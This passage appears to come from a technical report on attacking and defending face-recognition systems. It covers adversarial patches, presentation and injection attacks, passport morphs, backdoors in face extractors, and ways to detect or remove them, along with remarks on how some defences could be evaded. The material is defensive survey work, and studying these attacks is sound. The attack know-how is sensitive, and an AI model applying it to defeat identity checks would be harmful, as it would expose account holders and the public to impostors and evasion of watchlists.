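Recent physical tests have mostly measured evasion. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead patch using about 10,000 similarity scores from a public ArcFace model. Ten people wore printed copies and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. The researchers compared each video frame with a gallery that included ten photographs of each participant. ArcFace ranked someone other than the wearer first in 63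 to 72 percent of frames. FaceNet, which they had not used to design the patch, did so in 92 to 99 percent.

FaceNet seems to be easily misled by anything on the forehead, though. In a digital test, pasting a stranger's forehead onto the face made FaceNet reject 68 percent of genuine pairs, and the designed patch made it reject 86 percent. ArcFace, the model that the researchers had queried, rejected only 6 percent with the stranger's forehead and 81 percent with the patch. The patch's design clearly mattered for ArcFace, but much of the apparent transfer to FaceNet may come from covering the forehead.

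A patch that works in two-thirds of frames may also be too unreliable to beat a live watchlist, because it has to work for as long as the wearer is in view. If each frame has a 65 percent chance of failing to identify the wearer, the chance that ten independent frames all fail is 0.65^10, or about 1.3 percent. The real chance is higher, because successive frames are far from independent and some of the correct matches might score below a strict threshold.

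In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested patterns against a commercial camera. They designed the patterns using three public extractors and displayed them on a phone that each of five volunteers held near their mouth. The camera failed to identify the volunteer in 48 or 56 percent of trials, depending on the version of the method, compared with 24 to 28 percent for older patterns. A blank screen or a random pattern didn't prevent recognition. On Face++, a commercial service, the new patterns lowered the similarity to about 0.76 or 0.78, barely lower than with the older patterns, so success against one product doesn't reliably predict success against another.

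Simulations can greatly overstate these effects. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed striped face paint to protect people's privacy at events such as protests. The best pattern reduced the average accuracy of ten networks to 26 percent when an image generator added it to photographs. When the researchers painted it on 20 real people, accuracy fell only to 80 percent, from 99.5 percent with bare faces. A random pattern lowered it to 95 percent. Five of the ten networks stayed above 90 percent with the best pattern, while two versions of FaceNet dropped to 49 and 55 percent.

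The real photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day, which made recognition easy. Several participants reported that Face ID did not unlock their phones while they wore the paint, perhaps because a phone's matching threshold is much stricter than the one used in the laboratory. Paint that fails to prevent recognition in the laboratory might therefore still prevent a match on a watchlist system with a strict threshold.

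Recent evidence on impersonation is more limited. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector* (2025) describes an attack that projects a pattern of light onto the attacker's face. Similarity scores were only 14 percent lower on average than with the digital version. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) also chose a projector for *ProjAttacker*, because earlier physical attacks often failed liveness detection and struggled to impersonate more than one target. However, *Face De-Identification* mentions printed three-dimensional face coverings that got past four commercial liveness services, two mobile systems and two access control systems. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that these coverings need special printing and a precise fit.

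Staff can ask people to take off an accessory, but paint is slow to remove, and an unattended door has no staff to ask. The alternatives are to make the model more resistant to these attacks or to detect altered pictures before they reach it.

### The 2025 adversarial attack challenge

A competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) compared both alternatives. The organisers gave teams clean photographs and copies altered by ten attack methods (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*). The final test used four methods, three of them new to the teams. The organisers designed the attacks without access to the teams' models, so these attacks also depended on transfer.

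In the detection track, the software had to tell altered pictures from clean ones. The organisers ranked the entries by four measures, including the two error rates below.

| Entry, in final order | Altered pictures missed | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
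| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

BioLab's first entry almost never missed an attack, but it would be hard to use at a border because, at 800,000 crossings a day, it would flag about 28,000 honest travellers. Team-Roma's entry would flag about 3,400 but miss far more attacks, mainly pictures with a grid of black lines across the face.

In the resilience track, teams had to build recognition models that stayed accurate under attack. The organisers scored each model with

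robustness = (1 − *E*) × (1 − *A*),

where *A* is the attack success rate and *E* is the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Team-Roma won with (1 − 0.2593) × (1 − 0.3084) = 0.51. The two entries from a team called Gradient Ascent each scored 0.42, and SaeidUCC scored 0.24.

Team-Roma's defence was to blur each picture slightly before recognition. This removes much of the fine noise that many attacks add, and one impersonation method succeeded only 6 percent of the time against it. Blurring does little against large, visible damage. The grid of lines prevented recognition in 71 percent of attempts, and an attack that corrupts the strongest part of each pixel's value did so in 82 percent. SaeidUCC had used adversarial training, which adds altered pictures to the training data, and finished last. *A comprehensive survey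 of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) notes that this method tends to protect a model only against the attacks used in training. SaeidUCC's model also performed poorly on clean pictures, with an equal error rate of 39 percent.

Two of the four methods were used for both evasion and impersonation, which allows a fair comparison. Against the entries from Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent, evasion succeeded about twice as often as impersonation with the same method. Tremoço and colleagues say this pattern held for every team, but in the figures for SaeidUCC, impersonation succeeded more often.

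The competition used only digital changes to image files, so its scores apply more directly to a service that accepts uploaded pictures than to a camera at a door. Even the winning model had an equal error rate of 4 percent without any attack, far higher than a good commercial product's.

### Printed photographs, screens and masks

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake face, such as a photograph of the victim. The fake needs no special pattern, and only the liveness detector can stop a good photograph.

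Most cues arise because the face has been photographed twice, first for the original picture and again when the face system captures the print or screen. The second photograph adds traces such as printing dots, odd colours, reflections from glossy paper, or wavy stripes where the screen's pixels and the camera's pixels don't line up. A flat print also lacks depth, so the nose doesn't shift against the cheeks when the print turns. Passive detectors check for such traces without requiring the user to do anything. Active detectors prompt the user to blink or turn, which a photograph can't do but a well-chosen video might. Some devices add an infrared or depth camera, which makes flat fakes much easier to reject but helps less against a three-dimensional mask.

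The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for these tests. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the detector accepts as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live faces that it rejects as fake. As with the match threshold, there is a trade-off, since making the detector stricter lowers the APCER but raises the BPCER.

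Testers have to calculate the APCER separately for each kind of fake, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector rejects all 900 prints and all 900 replayed videos in a test but accepts 50 of 100 masks. It misses only 2.6 percent of the fakes overall, but an attacker with a mask has an even chance of passing.

In 2023, NIST published its first report on liveness detection since separating face analysis from recognition testing (Biometric Update, *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*). NIST tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers against nine kinds of attack, and no algorithm caught all nine. The results are three years old and cover software that analyses ordinary images, not products with depth cameras.

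New kinds of fake faces keep appearing. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) deals with faces printed on clothing. Earlier research had found leading recognition systems highly vulnerable to this attack. A blink check would catch a printed face, but a system that only looks for a face in a crowd may not use one. Software that detects people's bodies offers a simple remedy, because it can tell whether a face is on somebody's chest.

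*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) uses a 19th-century theatre illusion. A tilted pane of glass between the attacker and the camera reflects a picture of the victim, so the camera captures the two faces on top of each other. The attacker can make the victim's face stronger or weaker by changing the brightness. When the reflection was strong, three liveness detectors accepted 80 to 96 percent of video frames.

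That figure is weaker evidence about the reflection than it seems, because the "attacker" in these tests was also a photograph on a laptop screen. The detectors should have rejected the screen as a fake, but they accepted 90 to 95 percent of frames even without a reflection. The test therefore shows that these three detectors were bad at recognising that screen, but it doesn't show how they would treat a living person behind the glass.

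The attack was also weak at impersonation. The five recognition models matched at most 7 percent of frames to the intended victim at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 percent, which is very loose. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report 33 percent for one model at an FMR of 5 percent, but most of those matches were with a third person whose picture they hadn't used. Such matches might help an attacker get through a door that opens for anyone enrolled, but they wouldn't open a particular customer's account.

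Age checks are easier to pass because any adult face will do. In July 2025, soon after Britain's age-check rules took effect, the magazine PC Gamer reported that its staff had passed the facial age check on the chat service Discord with a video game character. They pointed the camera at the character on a screen and, when the check required an open mouth, changed the character's expression in the game. The age estimate may well have been reasonable, since the character is modelled on a middle-aged actor. The liveness check failed because the character could make the required movement.

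An operator can reduce the risk by combining several liveness cues, so that a fake has to pass a check on each one, and by limiting retries. These defenses don't help if somebody has planted a backdoor in the liveness detector.

### Fakes fed into the software

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds the software a picture or video file in place of the camera's signal. This is easiest to do on the attacker's own phone during a bank's remote identity check.

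Injection defeats many liveness cues at once. An injected file has no printing dots, wavy stripes or screen edges, because nobody has photographed it from paper or a screen. A recording of the real victim contains natural skin, depth and blinking. If the check asks for particular movements, the attacker can use software that generates the victim's face as he moves his own. A liveness detector trained to recognise paper and screens may find neither and accept the fake. To catch a generated face, it would have to find traces of the generator, which change whenever generators improve.

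There are few independent figures on how often injection works against complete products. Kim and colleagues sent rebuilt faces directly to Amazon's service with a high success rate, which shows what an attacker could gain from a successful injection but not how hard the injection would be.

One defence is to verify where the signal came from. A phone's protected hardware can sign a statement that the bank's app is unaltered and running on a real phone rather than a program imitating one. A camera with its own secret key could sign each picture as it leaves the sensor, so that the bank could reject any picture without a valid signature. The app can also look for signs that software has replaced the camera, such as unusual frame timing or camera properties that don't fit the phone model. These checks are much weaker in a web browser on an ordinary computer, where the bank controls less of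 the software. They may also exclude honest customers with old or modified phones.

Another defence is to test whether the picture responds to something the attacker can't predict. The app might flash colours on the phone's screen and look for their reflection on the face. Six flashes, each in one of four colours, give 4^6 = 4,096 possible sequences, so a recording made in advance would rarely show the right one. Software that generates the face live could add the reflections, but it would have to do so convincingly and almost without delay.

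Signal checks and liveness checks address different attacks. A signature on a picture shows only that the sensor recorded it, so an attacker can still hold a printed photo in front of an uncompromised camera. But the attacker then has to make a physical fake, which leaves traces that a liveness check can look for.

The ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover only fakes presented to the sensor, so a product can pass a presentation attack test without anyone having tried to inject a picture. In 2024 CEN, the European standards committee, published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for testing injection attack detection. It treats the injection method separately from the fake content, because a product might block a certain method whatever the content, or recognise certain content however it arrives. ISO and IEC then began work on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. A buyer should ask which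 kind of test a supplier's certificate refers to.

### One passport photograph for two people

A morph is a photograph that blends two or more faces. If a passport office accepts one, it issues a genuine document that more than one person can use. The paper, chip and digital signature are all valid, so checking the document won't expose the fraud. Ngan and Grother (2025) write in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that nobody knows how common morphs are. Border and immigration officers found the known cases through their ordinary checks.

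The geometry of embeddings explains why both people match. If two people's directions on the sphere have similarity *c*, a morph whose embedding lies halfway between them has a similarity to each of

√((1 + *c*) / 2).

For strangers with *c* = 0, this similarity is 0.71. A new photograph of either person will differ somewhat from that person's typical direction. If its similarity to that direction is 0.7, its similarity to the morph is about 0.7 × 0.71 = 0.5, which is still above a threshold of 0.4. The merging backdoor achieves something similar by changing the model instead of the picture.

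A morph works better when the two people look alike. With *c* = 0.3, its similarity to each rises to 0.81. It is also more likely to get past an officer, who would probably notice a blend of a man and a woman but may have no reason to doubt a blend of two men of similar age and appearance.

Real morphs aren't exactly halfway between two faces, but the calculation suggests why better recognition has not solved the problem. If a more accurate extractor raises the similarity of genuine pairs from 0.7 to 0.9, it also raises the morph's similarity from 0.5 to 0.64. Operators choose the threshold to keep out unrelated strangers, and both morph values are well above it. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that leading developers' ordinary error rates have fallen markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs has improved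 little if at all. It also mentions a hope at NIST that algorithms able to tell twins apart would reject morphs. This is plausible because such an algorithm could use a threshold high enough to exclude a face halfway between two people.

Detection software comes in two forms. A single-image detector examines only the suspicious photograph and looks for traces of blending, such as a smeared iris, uneven skin or odd edges around the nostrils. A two-image detector also receives a trusted photograph, such as one just taken at a border gate, and compares the identities in the two.

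Single-image detectors work well on the morphing methods they were trained on and often very poorly on others. An early example is *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), in which detectors generally missed more than 88 percent of morphs when false alarms were held to one in 100 genuine photographs. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5 percent of morphs made with the university's own method. The same morphs were much harder for it to detect after printing and scanning, which is a practical problem because some passport offices accept paper photographs by post.

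Two-image detectors are more consistent across blending methods, and they have improved. In 2020 they also missed most morphs when allowing one false alarm in 100. In May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST said that one of the leading algorithms catches about 72 percent at that setting, according to Biometric Update. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page ranks the algorithms at a stricter setting of three false alarms in 1,000, at which any detector will miss more.

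Suppose a border gate checks 10,000 travellers a day and one carries a morph. If the detector wrongly flags one honest traveller in 100, it will flag about 100 of them and have a 72 percent chance of detecting the morph. More than 99 percent of its alarms will be false. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating flagged cases afterwards, which avoids stopping honest travellers but lets the impostor through that day.

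Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the detector so that the number of alarms fits the staff available to review them. They also mention loosening the match threshold slightly at automatic gates to compensate for the detector's false alarms, which add to the face matcher's false rejections. The gate would then catch some morphs but admit a few more ordinary impostors, which is worthwhile only if morphs are reasonably common at that border.

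A reviewer can look for scars, moles or an ear shape that appear in only one of the two pictures. When somebody renews a passport, searching the passport gallery can also help, because a morph may strongly match two different people. A photograph of a twin may do the same, so a strong match to two people is only a reason to investigate.

The more dependable remedy is to take the photograph at the issuing office, so that the applicant cannot submit a blended file. Ngan and Grother write that such trusted capture can reduce the threat significantly. It also costs money and requires every applicant to travel, including those who live abroad. A country that introduces it still has to accept older passports until they expire, and foreign passports from offices that accept applicants' own pictures. A second biometric, such as fingerprints taken from the applicant in person, would protect a border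 even while those passports remain in use, provided the officer can compare the prints with the holder's.

### What a backdoor demands in comparison

The table compares the attacks in their usual form. Some variants demand more or less.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who can use it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accessory | A stand-in extractor and a design that survives the camera | Usually one wearer, sometimes many | Transfer to an unknown product; staff |
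| Presentation attack | A picture of the victim and a print, screen or mask | Anyone who has the fake | Liveness detector; staff |
| Injection attack | A picture or video of the victim and control of the device | Anyone with that control | Signal checks; cameras the operator owns |
| Morph | Photographs of both people and a passport application | The people in the blend | Capture at the issuing office |
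| Backdoor through poisoned data | Influence over training, and usually an accomplice who enrols with the trigger | Anyone with the trigger | Supervised enrolment; checks on the data |
| Backdoor through edited weights | The model before the buyer installs it, and photographs of the chosen people | The chosen people | Getting a particular buyer to install it |

A backdoor is rarely the easiest way for a thief to get into one victim's account. The thief would have to influence the model long before the theft and still get past the camera, while a photograph or an injected video requires no access to the supplier. A backdoor becomes more attractive when many people need to get in repeatedly, when the liveness detector reliably stops fakes, or when the system is a watchlist and the attacker wants to evade recognition every time without wearing anything to fool the camera.

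A morphing attack resembles an all-to-one backdoor in that both require someone to enrol with a manipulated face. The accomplice in a morphing attack takes a similar risk to the person who enrols for a backdoor, because the passport carries her name. But she and the impostor must choose each other before she applies, and nobody else can use the passport, whereas a backdoor trigger can be copied for people the enrolled person has never met.

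Operators also respond differently to fakes and backdoors. A bank that learns of a new kind of fake can update its liveness detector without changing any templates. If it discovers a backdoor in its extractor, it has to replace the extractor with one it can trust and compute new templates for all its customers. If it hasn't kept their photographs, it has to ask them to enrol again.

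## Finding and removing backdoors, and what testing misses

An ordinary accuracy test won't show a bank that its extractor has a backdoor, because a backdoored model handles normal photographs much like a clean one. Le Roux and colleagues compared clean and poisoned extractors over a wide range of thresholds and found similar error rates wherever training had succeeded, even for extractors that matched every pair of faces with the trigger.

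Testing with more photographs does very little to expose a backdoor. A trigger works only if it appears in a test picture, and the tester doesn't know what it looks like. If the backdoor acts on chosen people, the test has to include them. Comparing every pair in a set of one million people, with one photograph of each person, takes about 500 billion comparisons. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, these would produce about 500,000 ordinary false matches, and a merging backdoor would add one more.

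This also makes it hard to say how common backdoors are. According to *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, detection methods are so limited that researchers can only speculate whether anyone has used such an attack outside the laboratory. Defenders therefore look for other signs in the model's responses, its weights, its input images or its training data.

### Working backwards to the trigger

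If a face classifier has a backdoor, there should be some small pattern that makes it give almost any face the same name. Raj and colleagues search for such a pattern separately for each person the classifier knows. Using 200 clean photographs *x*, a program looks for the pattern *v* that minimizes the average of

ℓ(*f*(*x* + *v*), *t*) + λ₁ TV(*v*) + λ₂ ‖*v*‖₁.

The first term is the penalty when the network *f* fails to give the name *t*. TV(*v*) measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns, and ‖*v*‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it favours small ones. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these last two terms.

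The result is usually a smudge that nobody could wear. A second program takes pictures of 50 real accessories, such as hats, sunglasses and false moustaches. It places each one where it best fits the smudge and counts how often the network then outputs the name *t*.

This method found the right kind of object within five guesses 74 percent of the time. With 101 unrelated objects added to the collection, it still succeeded 68 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for trying everything. When the trigger was a combination of two objects, it identified the right pair in only 20 percent of cases, but the pairs it proposed activated the backdoor 89 percent of the time on average, which would be enough to show the owner that something was wrong.

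It is harder to tell whether a network has a backdoor at all. In a test on ten poisoned and ten clean networks, the method reportedly flagged half of the clean networks and 94 percent of the poisoned ones, though that percentage is hard to reconcile with a group of ten. Raj and colleagues think the clean networks had accidental backdoors, which were associations they had learned between an ordinary accessory and one person. An owner might want to know about such a flaw, but a buyer who rejected every flagged network would turn away many honest suppliers.

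*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains why such searches miss some backdoors and report others that don't exist. Without the training data, the only evidence of a backdoor is its effect on the network's weights, which may be faint if the attacker poisoned few pictures. Some classes also have such distinctive features that they look like backdoor targets even in a clean network. The paper proposes searching only for patterns that differ from the suspected target class's normal features, which requires a few clean pictures of each class.

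These methods suit liveness detectors and age classifiers, which have only a few classes to check. Le Roux and colleagues recommend protecting liveness detectors with defences developed for classifiers. But a feature extractor has no classes, so the program has no target name *t*. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) mentions DECREE, a method that finds backdoors in general image networks without class outputs. The survey also describes research on defences for specialised vision models as limited.

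### Searching the weights

Unnervik (2024) tried to detect backdoored networks from their weights alone in *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*. The first experiment used 30 clean and 22 backdoored versions of FaceNet, with only the last layers retrained. A statistical model of normal weights, built from 18 of the clean networks, perfectly separated the other 12 from the backdoored ones.

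The method stopped working reliably when training could change more layers. In a larger experiment with 193 clean networks and 18 working backdoored ones, Unnervik scored how well each layer separated the two groups, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. The layer that had worked before scored about 0.56, and the best layer scored 0.78. Unnervik suspects that the backdoor spreads through the network when more layers can change. The method also requires the original training data and enough computing power to train many clean networks, and a buyer with both could train a model instead of buying one.

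Some backdoors may leave no usable trace in a model's weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for a certain class of networks, a dishonest developer can train a backdoored model whose weights are statistically almost identical to those of an honestly trained one. No examination of the weights can then detect the backdoor much better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power. The developer keeps a secret list of numbers that lets them create adversarial examples for the model much more easily than anyone else can.

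The developer can also use the same secret legitimately, to prove who trained the model. This takes just two queries, because the model gives nearly the same output for the secret list as for a list of zeros.

The theorem doesn't cover every face extractor, but practical scanners also miss backdoors. *IU* (2026) describes a backdoor for general image classifiers that two scanners failed to find in any of the affected models. Three common removal methods also left it largely effective.

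### Asking a second model

Unnervik's other method, model pairing, needs no access to the weights. It runs two models on every picture and checks whether they agree about the face. Their embeddings can't be compared directly, because each model arranges faces differently on its own sphere, so a small translator converts one into the other's terms:

*e*′ = *We* + *c*.

Here *e* is the first model's embedding, *W* is a table of weights and *c* is a list of numbers to add. A program adjusts *W* and *c* until *e*′ is as similar as possible to the second model's embedding of the same picture. The adjustment used about 13,000 photographs without names and took a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

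Suppose an intruder activates a backdoor in one of the models. That model maps his face close to the victim's embedding, while the other still maps it close to his own usual embedding. The similarity between the translated embedding and the second model's embedding drops, and the system raises an alarm.

Unnervik tested this on FaceNet models with a backdoor that let one chosen person pass as another when a pattern covered part of the face. The second model was either another FaceNet or a public model from InsightFace. The table shows the share of triggered pictures that raised no alarm, at three settings for false alarms on normal pictures. Paired figures come from translating in different directions.

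| Pair and size of pattern | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet and InsightFace, large | 76–91% | 37–49% | 2–13% |
| Backdoored FaceNet and InsightFace, small | 77–80% | 32–33% | 5–7% |
| Backdoored and clean FaceNet, large | 14–43% | 1–2% | 0% |
| Backdoored and clean FaceNet, small | 37–47% | 11–13% | 4% |
| Two backdoored FaceNets, large | 77% | 31% | 2% |
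| Two backdoored FaceNets, small | 43% | 12% | 4% |

The method works well only at a setting that produces many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a border with 800,000 crossings a day would have 40,000 false alarms a day. An office door with 200 entries a day would have ten, which a receptionist could handle. Innocent people wearing something similar to the trigger would be flagged more often. At the same setting, pairs of clean models raised an alarm for 27 to 31 percent of faces with the large pattern.

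The table probably overstates how many real attacks would get through. Unnervik kept any backdoor that worked at least 80 percent of the time. When a backdoor failed on a picture, the two models could agree on the face, and the picture counted as a missed attack even though nobody had been accepted as someone else. Unnervik expects stronger backdoors to be easier to detect because they move the embedding further.

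In the last two rows of the table, model pairing still detected attacks when both models had backdoors. This suggests that the method does not need a model known to be clean, although Le Roux and colleagues write that it does. But the two backdoors must differ. If two suppliers trained on the same poisoned public dataset, their models might agree on the same mistake.

Le Roux and colleagues also suppose, without testing it, that pairing would work against all-to-one backdoors. This seems likely, and pairing might even detect the attack when the accomplice enrols in the trigger sunglasses, before any intruder arrives. Pairing might also catch a merging edit, because a second, unedited model would still distinguish the two people.

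The operator must pay to run two models, and an alarm doesn't show which one is at fault. A long period without alarms doesn't prove that either model is clean, because an attacker may not have used the backdoor yet.

### Retraining the backdoor away

A developer who has the weights can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Fine-tuning on clean pictures can remove a network's response to a trigger because the new training never includes the trigger. Fine-pruning first deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, because the backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the rest.

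Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, tested both methods on a classifier for 500 people, using a simple backdoor and a version they had strengthened to survive removal.

| | No defence | After fine-pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the simple backdoor | 83% | 11% | 3% |
| Success of the strengthened backdoor | 88% | 76% | 41% |
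| Accuracy with the simple backdoor | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy with the strengthened backdoor | 92% | 89% | 93% |

Fine-tuning worked better than fine-pruning and also improved accuracy. But even after fine-tuning, an intruder using the strengthened backdoor would succeed about two times in five.

Zhao and colleagues call this face test preliminary. They think that having only 14 photographs of each person made the network forget unusually easily and so helped the defences against the simple backdoor. The attack was also easier to notice than a good one should be, because both backdoors lowered accuracy on the test photographs by about eight percentage points from the untampered network's 100%.

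Strengthening a backdoor in this way requires control of the training, so a contractor who only supplies photographs can't do it.

Even ordinary backdoors often survive attempts to remove them. Zhao and colleagues also tested eight attacks against eight defences on general image classifiers. On one standard dataset, after the defences were applied, the ordinary versions succeeded 42 percent of the time on average and the strengthened versions 71 percent.

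Retraining a feature extractor is harder than retraining a classifier for 500 people, because the developer needs photographs of many thousands of people. With fewer, the extractor may lose the fine distinctions that let it recognise people who weren't in its training data.

### Cleaning the picture before recognition

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and removes the trigger from the picture. Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022), in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, trained a separate network to recognise poisoned pictures and added random noise to the ones it flagged. This reduced the attack success rate to 20 percent or less, while accuracy on normal faces fell by at most 2.4 percent. To make the test harder, they chose a face model that was especially easy to backdoor. However, the detector has to learn from examples of poisoned pictures, which a defender may not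 have.

*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) instead uses five vision-language models, which are general AI models that can answer questions about a picture. The system flags a picture if most of the models classify it as suspicious. Voting helps when the models make different mistakes. If each were right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right 99.1 percent of the time. But models trained on similar data may well miss the same triggers.

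The system then corrects each flagged picture by making small pixel changes that lead the face network away from the attacker's intended result. It calculates these changes much as an attacker would calculate an adversarial example. It corrects both the training photographs and the pictures that arrive in use, so an honest user whom the vote has wrongly flagged can still gain access. On three public datasets, the system detected and corrected every poisoned picture without reducing accuracy on clean ones.

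Wahida and colleagues designed the system for clean-label backdoors and for identification among known people. Their result is strong evidence that it works on the triggers they tested, but weaker evidence that it would work on an ordinary pair of sunglasses, which all five models may fail to flag. The correction may also be easier on training photographs than at a door, because training photographs are already labeled with the person's correct name, while the system at the door must still identify the person.

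Simpler checks test how the network responds when the picture is disturbed. In *FIDA*, Chen and colleagues mention STRIP, which looks for results that stay unusually stable. Disturbing a picture of an ordinary face soon changes the answer, but a backdoored network may keep giving the same answer as long as the trigger remains visible. SymND, a related method designed for general-purpose face networks, adds noise.

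### Removing people the network learns too quickly

The developer can also intervene during training. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that an extractor usually learns a simple trigger faster than it learns real faces. If all the pictures with a coloured square are labelled with one person's name, the network soon identifies that person's pictures more accurately than anyone else's.

The Early Identity Pruning defence counts how often the network correctly names each person in the training data. Every 500 batches of photographs, it deletes the person with the best score and resets the counts, stopping once it has removed ten people.

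In tests on five extractor designs, the attack success rate fell to zero by batch 3,000, after at most six removals. The defence also removed nine people who were not part of the attack, a small loss from a dataset of thousands, and the finished models were about as accurate as usual.

An attacker who knows about this defence could probably avoid it by giving the triggered photographs random names. This still produces an all-to-one backdoor, but no single person's photographs become especially easy to name, so there is no obvious person to remove. The attacker could also spread the poisoned photographs over more than ten names.

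Counting the photographs under each name would catch the crudest attacks before training starts. At the 5 percent poison rate in the team's main experiments, a twentieth of all the photographs would be labeled with one name. Early Identity Pruning would be most useful at much lower rates, where a count might miss the poisoned name. Le Roux and colleagues also suggest that future work look for poisoned embeddings among the templates, since an all-to-one attack depends on enrolling one.

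### Which defences a buyer can use

Each defence needs access that many buyers don't have. The table is for a closed commercial product, whose buyer sees the final decisions but not the weights or the training data.

| Defence | What it needs | Can the buyer of a closed product use it? | Does it work without a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | The network, fixed classes and clean photographs | No | No |
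| Model pairing | A second model and embeddings from both | Only if the product reveals its embeddings | Possibly |
| Fine-pruning and fine-tuning | The weights and clean photographs | No | It depends on which layers change |
| Cleaning the picture | A trigger that the detector can recognise | Partly, if the buyer can process pictures first | No |
| Early Identity Pruning | Control of training and a poisoned name that stands out | No | No |

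A free public model is therefore easier to check than a closed one, but also easier to tamper with. A lock maker who downloads an extractor can check its rank for missing directions, fine-tune it and pair it with another model, while a police force that buys a closed product mostly has to trust the supplier.

The buyer of a closed product can still run a limited test. Staff could photograph different people wearing the same hat, glasses or mask, enrol some of them and see whether the others match. They should repeat the test on an unrelated product, because even a clean extractor produces more similar outputs for different people when their eyes are covered. A large difference between the products would be a reason to investigate. The test can find only triggers that staff think of trying, and it can't find a backdoor that acts on chosen people.

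To use model pairing, a buyer could sign a contract that requires the supplier to give access to the embeddings. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can run a second complete product and compare the two decisions. For example, if one product matches a traveller to her passport and the other gives a very low score, an officer can look at her more closely. This would help against merging backdoors, though disagreements not caused by a backdoor would also create work.

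### Checks before purchase

Testing a finished model misses so much that a buyer also has to ask how the supplier made it. A useful provenance record would list every dataset and pretrained network used to build the model, along with who collected the photographs, who labelled them and who could change the weights before delivery. The record can't prove that nobody tampered with the data, but it does show which other products are affected if someone later finds that one of the datasets was poisoned.

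The buyer can also ask the supplier for the largest number of photographs under any one name. Keeping that number low doesn't stop an attacker who uses many names, so the supplier should also control who can add photographs and check samples for repeated objects or patterns.

Buying from two suppliers reduces the risk only if their models are independent. Two suppliers may use the same public dataset, start from the same free extractor or hire the same labelling contractor. A buyer who plans to use model pairing should therefore compare the two provenance records.

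The buyer has to repeat these checks with every update, because a new version has new weights.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes some of these precautions a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components (model poisoning). The article also covers adversarial examples.

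The Act doesn't prescribe a detection method or limit how many backdoors a provider may miss. A provider could therefore scan its model, document the result and still deliver the model with a backdoor that no current scanner can find.

The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, such as matching live faces against a watchlist. That entry excludes systems that only verify a person's claimed identity, so it normally doesn't cover unlocking a phone or comparing a selfie with a passport. It therefore doesn't make Article 15 apply to many of the systems that an impostor would most want to enter. The Act does not apply to British police forces when they use such systems in Britain.

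The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses on this list, so a supplier or buyer can't rely on the original date. The 2024 text gives AI components of the EU's large border databases, including the Entry/Exit System, until the end of 2030 to comply if those components entered service before August 2027.

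The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty doesn't apply to those who publish ordinary components under a free and open-source licence. A company that builds a watchlist system around a free extractor remains responsible for the whole product, even though the extractor's author doesn't have to explain where the training photographs came from.

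No established public scheme seems to certify face models as free of backdoors. NIST's recognition tests measure errors on ordinary faces, and the liveness and injection standards test for fakes. The AI Act allows a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme to count as evidence of compliance with Article 15, but only for the requirements the certificate covers. A buyer offered such a certificate should ask whether the laboratory examined the weights and training data, and which kinds of backdoor it looked for.

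## What happens when a face system gets a person wrong

A bank or police force often learns that its face system is faulty only when the system makes a wrong decision. Who is harmed depends on the kind of mistake. When a search matches an innocent person to a suspect, that person may go to jail. When a system admits an impostor, the account holder, the bank or the taxpayer loses money. When it misses a wanted person, the mistake hurts anyone that person later harms. When it fails to recognise someone entitled to get in, that person may lose time, access or even a job.

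The best evidence concerns innocent people arrested by American police, because many of them sued. Their complaints describe the cases in detail but give only one side's account, and courts have not yet tested most of it.

### A Tennessee woman and a North Dakota fraud
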